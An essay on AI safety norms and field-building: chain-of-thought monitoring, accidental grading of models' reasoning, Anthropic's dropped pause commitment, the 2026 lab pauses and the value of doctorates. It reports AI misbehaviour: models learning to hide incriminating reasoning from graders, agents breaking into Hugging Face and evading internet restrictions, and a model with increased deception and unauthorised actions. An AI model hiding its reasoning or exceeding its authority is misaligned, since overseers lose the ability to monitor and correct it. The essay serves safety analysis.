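The rule reached the whole conference within one submission cycle. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers 1,898 statements from that year. Researchers often put little effort into them. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers. They tended to see the statement as a burden, and most spent less than two hours on it. The conference had given them little official guidance.

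*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) analysed whether the consequences described in 300 of the statements were good or bad, how specific and certain the authors were, and which areas they mentioned, such as privacy, jobs or the environment. This kind of analysis can show what authors were willing to write, but not whether the requirement led anyone to choose a safer project.

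There is firmer evidence that ethics review changed some papers. Reviewers could flag submissions, and the conference sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. Those eleven papers were a small number for a conference of that size.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. Authors now state whether their paper discusses harmful effects, and they may answer no if they explain why. Later versions also ask about safeguards for releasing models or data that are easy to misuse. The norm has lasted, but a company's researchers can satisfy it in minutes without their managers noticing. The conference's strongest penalty is rejecting a paper, which doesn't affect a company that never planned to publish one.

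### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should take care to preserve this means of monitoring. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

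A model's written reasoning is informative because any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through it. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process each piece of text through a stack of layers, and information from a later layer can get back to an earlier one only through the words the model has already written. The text therefore serves as the model's working memory. People can usually understand it because models learn from human writing. Even when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a model that is about to cheat will often write something like "Let's hack".

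Korbak and colleagues warned that companies could lose this advantage without meaning to. If training rewards only correct answers, the text may drift away from ordinary English. If training also rewards reasoning that looks tidy or harmless, the text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. New kinds of model might reason without words. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure readability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not ask for an absolute rule, because supervising the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model safer.

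Their argument implies that companies should not grade a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader often scores the attempts. If the grader can see the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, published in May 2026, says the company has a policy against grading the reasoning because its own earlier research showed that models can learn to do this. Company researchers therefore helped create the norm, and outsiders did not have to force it on them.

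OpenAI also did much of what Korbak and colleagues had asked for. Five months after their paper, it introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. It later released test data and code for other developers, and added results to the published safety documents of four existing models. By October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* had already proposed an inexpensive way for any capable language model to rate how readable and complete another model's reasoning is.

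Companies did not always follow a norm they agreed with. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the models' reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models. It found no clear loss of readability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern.

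Redwood gave an example of what the tests could miss. Suppose a model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall readability score stayed the same. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so such mentions would occur in about 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts. Redwood's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error, so the example is less worrying than Redwood suggested. But training runs are large enough that even a rare signal might matter.

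Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. Its training exposed the models' reasoning in about 8% of attempts for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes earlier errors with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4. Staff at both companies accepted the norm but had no reliable way to check that their systems complied. OpenAI found its errors only after building an automated detector, and by then it had released the models.

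The reasoning has become less readable anyway. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable", but it didn't give a cause. Redwood notes that a model can pick up unreadable reasoning by training on an earlier model's output, and that pressure to make final answers look good can spread to the reasoning. A company could therefore keep its graders from ever seeing the reasoning and still lose much of what the norm was meant to protect.

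The norm may still have a larger effect. OpenAI now proposes that AI companies agree on capability thresholds, and that the safeguards for passing the first threshold focus on how well people can monitor the models. The proposal builds on an essay its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki also co-authored Korbak and colleagues' paper.

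### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company loses little by keeping a grader from seeing some text, but it can lose its position in the market by stopping development. With its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic tried to establish a norm that included stopping. The policy required the company to have specified safeguards ready if a model reached a specified level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outstripped the company's ability to comply.

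In February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. According to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), the company had hoped that the policy would put pressure on its own staff, that rivals would copy it and that laws would follow. All of this happened to some extent. The policy pushed Anthropic to build filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks.

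Other hopes failed. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to persuade governments and competitors that a danger had arrived, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that says protecting a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

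Competition was also part of the explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Unclear thresholds and weak government support would matter much less to a company that could wait without falling behind. The parts of the norm that survived and became law were mostly those that demanded little of companies, such as publishing a framework and testing models. The promise to stop, which demanded the most, lasted 29 months.

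The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets nonbinding public safety goals and requires a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that walking back a promise does harm even when the reason is good. If he is right, the next voluntary promise from any AI company will be less credible.

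### "Pacing the Frontier" and the pauses of 2026

Five months later, people at the leading companies said in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (28 July 2026), that competition was the problem. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, all working at companies that build advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported a higher count the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

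Frontier lab employees wrote in an open letter that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagreed among themselves.

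The letter is weak evidence that staff forced their employers to act, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies not to loosen limits on military uses of AI. Both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, so signatures alone evidently don't make a company give up a government contract.

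Several pauses followed the July letter, but an incident or a failed test came before most of them.

| Company and time | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Paused staff access to a model trained for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed |
| OpenAI, August | Halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
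| OpenAI, September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work, after an agent got past internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception, and actions beyond what users had authorised |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Delayed its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment, with no specific incident |

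OpenAI reported the first of these in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), eight days before the letter. The next day, it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* again gave the breach as a reason, along with Astra's hacking abilities. The letter therefore can't explain the earliest pauses, and OpenAI didn't give it as a reason for the later ones. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the GPT-6.1 decision as the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company with no interest in safety norms might have made the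 same choice.

Norms probably did affect how OpenAI responded, however. It could have closed the security hole and carried on, but it had a framework with a "Critical" threshold, of the kind that spread after Anthropic's 2023 policy, and signs that Astra might have crossed that threshold. Monitoring of models' written reasoning was also ready to expand, and OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The incidents created the demand for safeguards, but the safeguards available to meet it depended on years of earlier work.

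Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a pause caused by norms. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei said the delay was meant to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety". More than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones.

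But Anthropic had room to wait. In September Zvi argued that its lead at the top end meant it could hold back new models after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed came out a few weeks before the delay, and may have alarmed the company's leaders more than any norm did. A six-week delay is also much less demanding than the open-ended pause the old policy implied.

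Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could help enforce other norms, for example by checking whether graders see a model's reasoning. Their independence is limited, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, so it wants shared ones. According to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. A body that can check compliance would address the weakness that undid Anthropic's promise, but if it only publishes guidance, a company that is falling behind will have the same reason to ignore it.

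### How quickly can a new norm matter?

Some of these norms formed quickly. Within a year, NeurIPS changed what every author submitted. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, made an early case for reading models' reasoning, and by the end of that year the company had a set of tests for it. Rivals copied Anthropic's policy within months, although California took two years to turn part of it into law. A norm started in early 2027 could therefore affect company practice by mid-2028. The chance that this would happen before transformative AI is more than 90% on Ord's forecast, but probably below one half on the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

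But the work behind a norm starts before the norm does. Korbak and colleagues could get agreement across rival companies because people who cared about safety already held senior research jobs there. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, for example, was a coauthor. Like academic standing, new norms in the next three years will depend mostly on people the field has already trained.

A norm's content matters as much as its age. A rule has a good chance of spreading within three years if it takes few resources to follow, if engineers can check it and if breaking it would leave a company less able to understand its own models. A rule that requires a company to fall behind its rivals probably won't hold without a law, an agreement or a frightening incident. Preparing such a rule in advance can still be worthwhile, because companies will turn to whatever is ready when an incident happens.

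After AI takes over most AI development, a norm's value will depend on how companies enforce it. Human engineers' habits will do little once AI agents write and launch the training runs. Redwood warns that current AI systems mainly try to do well on whatever their training might check, so they could easily miss a mistake such as showing the reasoning to a grader. OpenAI's automated detector doesn't depend on anyone remembering the rule. Researchers who want their norms to outlast the arrival of transformative AI should write automated checks like this now, while people can still test whether they work.

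## Who should take on slow projects, given what they cost urgent work?

The person who writes the automated check, supervises the doctoral student or persuades the conference to open a safety track could usually be doing something more urgent. All five arguments for slow projects face this problem. Slow and urgent projects both need senior researchers' time, donors' money and people in training who could already be useful.

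Senior people are the scarcest of these. Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, reports that METR has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. Todd said more money would help METR hire people and buy computing power, but the staff it needs could earn huge salaries building more capable AI.

Supervising one student takes less time than people often assume. If a weekly meeting and its preparation take two hours, a supervisor spends about 100 hours a year on a student who works perhaps 2,000. Each hour of supervision supports 20 hours of research, though a beginner's hours are worth much less than a supervisor's. Starting a new research group takes far more time, because the professor also has to raise money, hire people and design courses before anyone produces anything.

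### What student groups cost

One person who started an AI safety club at college now regrets much of the time it took, because it got in the way of building skills for direct work, which they think has done significantly more good. By contrast, few people worked on AI safety in the city of the founders in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, and for some of them organising was the first step towards conferences, workshops and fellowships elsewhere. A club therefore takes the most away from urgent work when its founder could already get a research job.

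A critic of university community building thought it suited AI safety badly because fewer than 1% of a group's members would get jobs in the field. At the time, Anthropic and Redwood Research were receiving about 100 applications for each technical research post. The critic wanted organisers to recruit for specific jobs instead of sustaining a community. One reply was that the companies' vague job adverts had attracted many unqualified applicants, so the ratio made the field look harder to enter than it was. Another was that general AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get.

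Georgia Tech's AI safety group gives some idea of how much time slow projects take. In the 2024–25 academic year it ran 16 introductory groups of six to eight students, which met for 90 minutes a week. Over six weeks, that is 144 hours of discussion. Fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, so the group gained at most about 22 people, or one for every six or seven hours of discussion. Planning and recruitment would add to that, but other students did most of this work. It took little time from urgent research unless those organisers could have been doing that research themselves.

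### Could safety research do harm?

Urgent safety work may also increase overall risk by leading companies to release dangerous models they would otherwise hold back. Suppose a company will release a model if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, while the public would accept no more than 1%. At 12%, the company holds the model back. Researchers then fix its most obvious faults, the risk falls to 8%, and the company releases it. Although the model is safer, the research has exposed the world to more danger by allowing its release, unless a less careful company would have released something similar anyway.

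Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, generalizes this worry. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials can easily understand it. They probably won't allow an AI system's release while they know of such a problem, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems they don't understand. Dai concludes that explaining an obscure problem to leaders is almost as good as solving it, and that once they understand it, safety researchers should consider moving on to something more obscure.

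All of this assumes that leaders stop when they see a problem. One commenter doubted it because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in the "MechaHitler" incident. The evidence from 2026 supports Dai more. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and unauthorised actions, which leaders could easily understand. The company had also worried about the earlier Astra's hacking abilities, but it released that model after restricting them, so work on an obvious danger had made the release acceptable.

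Other replies accept that leaders sometimes stop but dispute what follows:

- Some obscure problems may be impossible to solve until researchers have solved the obvious ones. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Paul Christiano, who defended early work on training models with human feedback partly on these grounds.
- One commenter distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could defend themselves in the same way.
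- Few problems are wholly obvious or wholly obscure, so working on one that leaders half understand may help them to understand it.
- Delay is not always safer. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* accepts that technical advances sometimes make humanity less safe, but notes that if AI comes too late, it might suddenly be able to use a large stock of spare computing power.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) argues that, without regulation, only cautious companies adopt the safeguards that researchers recommend. The safeguards slow them down, so reckless companies take the lead. The essay's author considers the claim that caution slows a company down the weakest step in this argument. OpenAI's complaint that its September pause hurt it competitively gives that claim some support. The author wants more money and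 people to go into policy and advocacy, if possible without cutting research.

According to the two arguments, research can speed up a careful company by giving it an easy fix or slow it down by revealing a new danger. Nobody has measured which happens more often, so the arguments give reason to doubt the value of safety research but don't show that it is harmful. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, takes roughly this view. In a passage quoted in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), he calls AI safety a great cause and says he has to live with the possibility that his overall impact will be negative.

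The argument matters to field-builders because a training programme increases whatever kind of work its students go on to do. If Dai is right, another hundred specialists in stopping jailbreaks could do less good than ten people who can explain an obscure danger to a minister. Dai's objection also applies less to slow conceptual research, since no company is waiting for a theory of idealised agents before it releases a model.

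### Is a doctorate a six-year delay?

The doctorate is the slow project that most people in the field have to decide about. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Alex Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, estimated how much value the delay loses, using a Metaculus question with a median of July 2027. The forecast gave a 9% chance that the event had already happened and a 41% chance that it would happen after January 2029, about six years away. If the event had not already happened, the chance that it was more than about six years away was therefore 41/91, or 45%. If work done after the event is worthless, a career that starts six years late keeps 45% of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a little over twice as effective.

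Lawsen thought the true loss was smaller because a doctorate resembles an entry-level research job, although American students often spend the first year or two in classes. Collin Burns, for example, produced a notable alignment paper in the second year of his doctorate. Some careers also require the degree, so skipping it would not get a person into them sooner. Lawsen therefore thought that how well a particular doctorate suits a person matters more than the forecast.

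The forecasts have since become much less favourable. Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that some forecasters with strong records saw a 10% chance of AI automating AI research that year, and that Jack Clark put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Together, these figures imply that if it doesn't happen in 2026, there is a 44% chance (40% divided by 90%) that it won't happen by the end of 2028 either. By Lawsen's method, a two-year delay would then keep 44% of a career's value, almost exactly what a six-year delay kept in 2023.

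Those figures stop at 2028, so extending them to a six-year doctorate requires a guess. For each later year, the table uses a 20% chance that the AI arrives if it hasn't already. It also shows the result if a doctoral student does half as much useful work as she would in a job, which makes the doctorate roughly a three-year delay.

| Forecast | Value kept after six years' delay | How many times more effective she must become | Value kept after three years' delay | How many times more effective she must become |
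|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's | about 75% | 1.3 | 90% | 1.1 |
| The figures Todd cited, extended | 18% | 5.5 | 36% | 2.8 |

Metaculus falls between the two. Under its March 2026 median forecast, a six-year doctorate starting in early 2027 would keep slightly under half of its value.

A doctorate could easily make someone 1.1 or 1.3 times as effective, but 2.8 times seems unlikely, because they would also have learned a lot in a job. Counting work done after the AI arrives at a fifth of its normal value would lower the required multiple from 2.8 to about 2. So the claim in Lawsen's title holds on Ord's forecast, where personal fit can easily outweigh the delay. On the shorter forecast, timelines decide the question for most people who want a doctorate mainly for the career that follows.

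### Is a year of work worth more now than later?

In a comment on Lawsen's post, Todd objected that the 45% assumes a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens. He estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. On that basis, moving a year of community building one year earlier makes it 10–20% more valuable, and an extra year of work now is worth 3 to 10 times as much as one done ten years from now.

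The upper end is too high for those growth rates. Ten years of growth at 10% a year multiplies a community by 2.6, and at 20% by 6.2. Growing tenfold in that time would require about 26% a year. Over six years, growth of 10–20% a year multiplies the community by 1.8 to 3.0.

He added the familiar points that some work has to happen in sequence and that the community may have more influence if AI arrives early. So someone who thinks short, medium and long timelines are equally likely might want the community to put 70% of its effort into short timelines and 15% into each of the others. If people should divide effort in proportion to its value, that split implies that effort does nearly five times as much good on short timelines as on medium or long ones. Given MacAskill and Taylor's estimates, a general premium that large is doubtful.

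Lawsen replied that Todd's growth argument fits community building better than doctorates. Delaying a year of community building doesn't change the quality of the work, whereas someone who takes a doctorate mostly gives up her most junior working years. He also expected people to understand AI better just before transformative AI arrives, and experienced researchers to become more useful as newcomers needed their guidance. Todd agreed that some work becomes more valuable closer to that point. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* now distinguishes similarly between movement builders, who have a stronger reason to start early because their work compounds, and alignment researchers, for whom what matters most is how much they finish before transformative AI arrives.

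The growth that makes field-building valuable in the long run is also a reason for people to start it now rather than first spend years on a degree.

Tristan Cook, another commenter, thought shorter timelines should at least reduce how many people in the community take doctorates, by raising the standard of personal fit. Lawsen doubted that anyone should decide centrally what fraction of a community does what. Unlike a student, though, a funder choosing between ten doctoral scholarships and twenty has to decide how many people to support in taking doctorates.

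### What makes a slow project safer

Useful output along the way matters most, because it shortens the real delay. In the table, if half of the doctorate counts as work, a student needs half as much improvement on the short forecast. Supervisors have a lot of control over this. In *It's our job to make doing PhDs better*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2014) advised them to treat students as assistant researchers and to make every year count, since nobody can be sure which year will be the last. She was thinking of students who leave for jobs, but the advice also suits students whose degrees AI may interrupt.

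An easy exit limits the loss if the forecast changes. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes leaving a doctorate in Germany, which was easier because of an earlier decision to reassess it at a set point. Leaving is usually easier than getting in, as Lawsen pointed out, so starting a doctorate keeps more options open than refusing one. But being able to leave helps only if people learn that timelines are short before the AI arrives, while there is still other work to switch to. *Should you do a PhD* adds that some universities reject applicants who already have a doctorate, and that people who drop out may struggle to get a second chance. Institutions find it harder to stop than students do, because people rarely recommend closing a programme that pays their salaries.

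A slow project that teaches transferable skills keeps some of its value if the technology changes. A doctorate can teach a student to generate and judge her own ideas, which is useful in almost any research job. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also warns that academics lack the computing power and model access for much current safety research, and calls this a medium-sized problem. Students can still work on interpretability, red-teaming and benchmarks. They can also test ideas on small models, though someone with a larger budget then has to adopt those ideas.

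It also matters who pays for a doctorate. One reply to that author argued that a doctorate is the easiest source of research funding for people who don't already have any. If a university would otherwise have given the place to someone with no interest in AI safety, the field gains a researcher without spending its own money. The student still pays part of the cost in lost earnings. *The Opportunity Cost of a PhD* (Benjamin, Miloucheva and Vigezzi, 2025) found in Canadian data that doctoral graduates earn significantly less than their peers early in their careers.

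### Different advice for different people

Todd's advice to 80,000 Hours listeners is based on three scenarios. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and general-purpose AI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stall and progress plateaus, possibly for decades. Building skills first is more worthwhile the later transformative AI arrives.

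Todd thinks that people become more useful with experience but that work has less leverage the later it is done, and that the best year to aim for is where the two trends cross. Suppose the first two scenarios are equally likely and work counts five times as much in the first. A graduate who would be ten times as useful after a decade in government scores 5 by preparing for the first scenario and 10 by preparing for the second, so the graduate should build skills. A senior official whose usefulness is already 100 and might reach 120 scores 500 for the first and 120 for the second, so the official should act now. If the first scenario were four times as likely as the second, the graduate would score 20 against 10 and should act now too. The interview took place before METR reported on Anthropic, so some students may now be in that position.

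| Person | Where urgent work is strongest | Slow work that costs least |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | Rarely, unless already skilled | A degree with research experience from the first year |
| Professor | Testing models, advising officials | Supervising a few students on problems that matter now |
| Funder | Paying for staff and computing power at groups like METR | Programmes that don't need the same senior staff |
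| Company or government employee | Decisions already on their desk | A few hours a week of mentoring |

The advice is least settled for first-year students. An organiser at the University of Chicago thinks that giving beginners their first research experience is one of the most valuable things a student group can do. It can let them join a safety organisation about a year sooner, though the whole path still takes at least three years. That is too slow for the shortest forecasts, but the organiser thinks university groups have much more leverage if transformative AI is more than five years away. The organiser admits to a bias, having always given short timelines less weight than most organisers do. Three Chicago students who took short timelines most seriously had already dropped out to act on them, which leaves the group with people for whom a longer plan makes sense.

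Georgia Tech's organisers partly disagree. They found that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no exposure to research, so they prefer to help the strongest students publish a first paper on AI safety. They also planned to spend less time training beginners, partly because of timelines. Chicago's approach is better where beginners have nowhere else to go. Experienced students manage its projects, and outside mentors spend little time on them.

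Students don't always need a long course to become useful. 80,000 Hours describes how Daniel Ziegler, who could already program, studied deep reinforcement learning for six weeks after college and then joined OpenAI's safety team. It estimates that even with five years left, a year of training is worth taking if it makes someone 30% more productive in the other four, since 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 is more than 5. A six-year degree isn't worth taking on that timeline unless the student does valuable work during it.

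Professors mainly have to decide which students to take. A professor who can test models or advise a government has a strong reason to accept students who can help with that work within a year, and to turn down a request to design a new degree. A professor without such opportunities gives up little urgent work by teaching. A machine-learning professor who has never worked on safety may do more by moving two existing students onto it than by admitting new ones.

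Todd thinks donations can do a lot in the next few years, while MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. A funder can act on both views by giving METR money to hire now and paying for doctorates under supervisors METR would never have hired. The grants conflict when they need the same senior researcher, so funders should ask who will supervise the students and what that person would otherwise do.

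People who already work at an AI company or in government should usually put urgent work first, since they can apply research directly and hear about problems as they arise. Bringing in others can still be worth their time. According to 80,000 Hours, Rashida Polk, a nurse for eight years, joined a technology-policy fellowship and was working on congressional hearings within two years. An official who spends an hour a week helping someone like her enter the field gives up little and may gain a colleague before the end of 2028.
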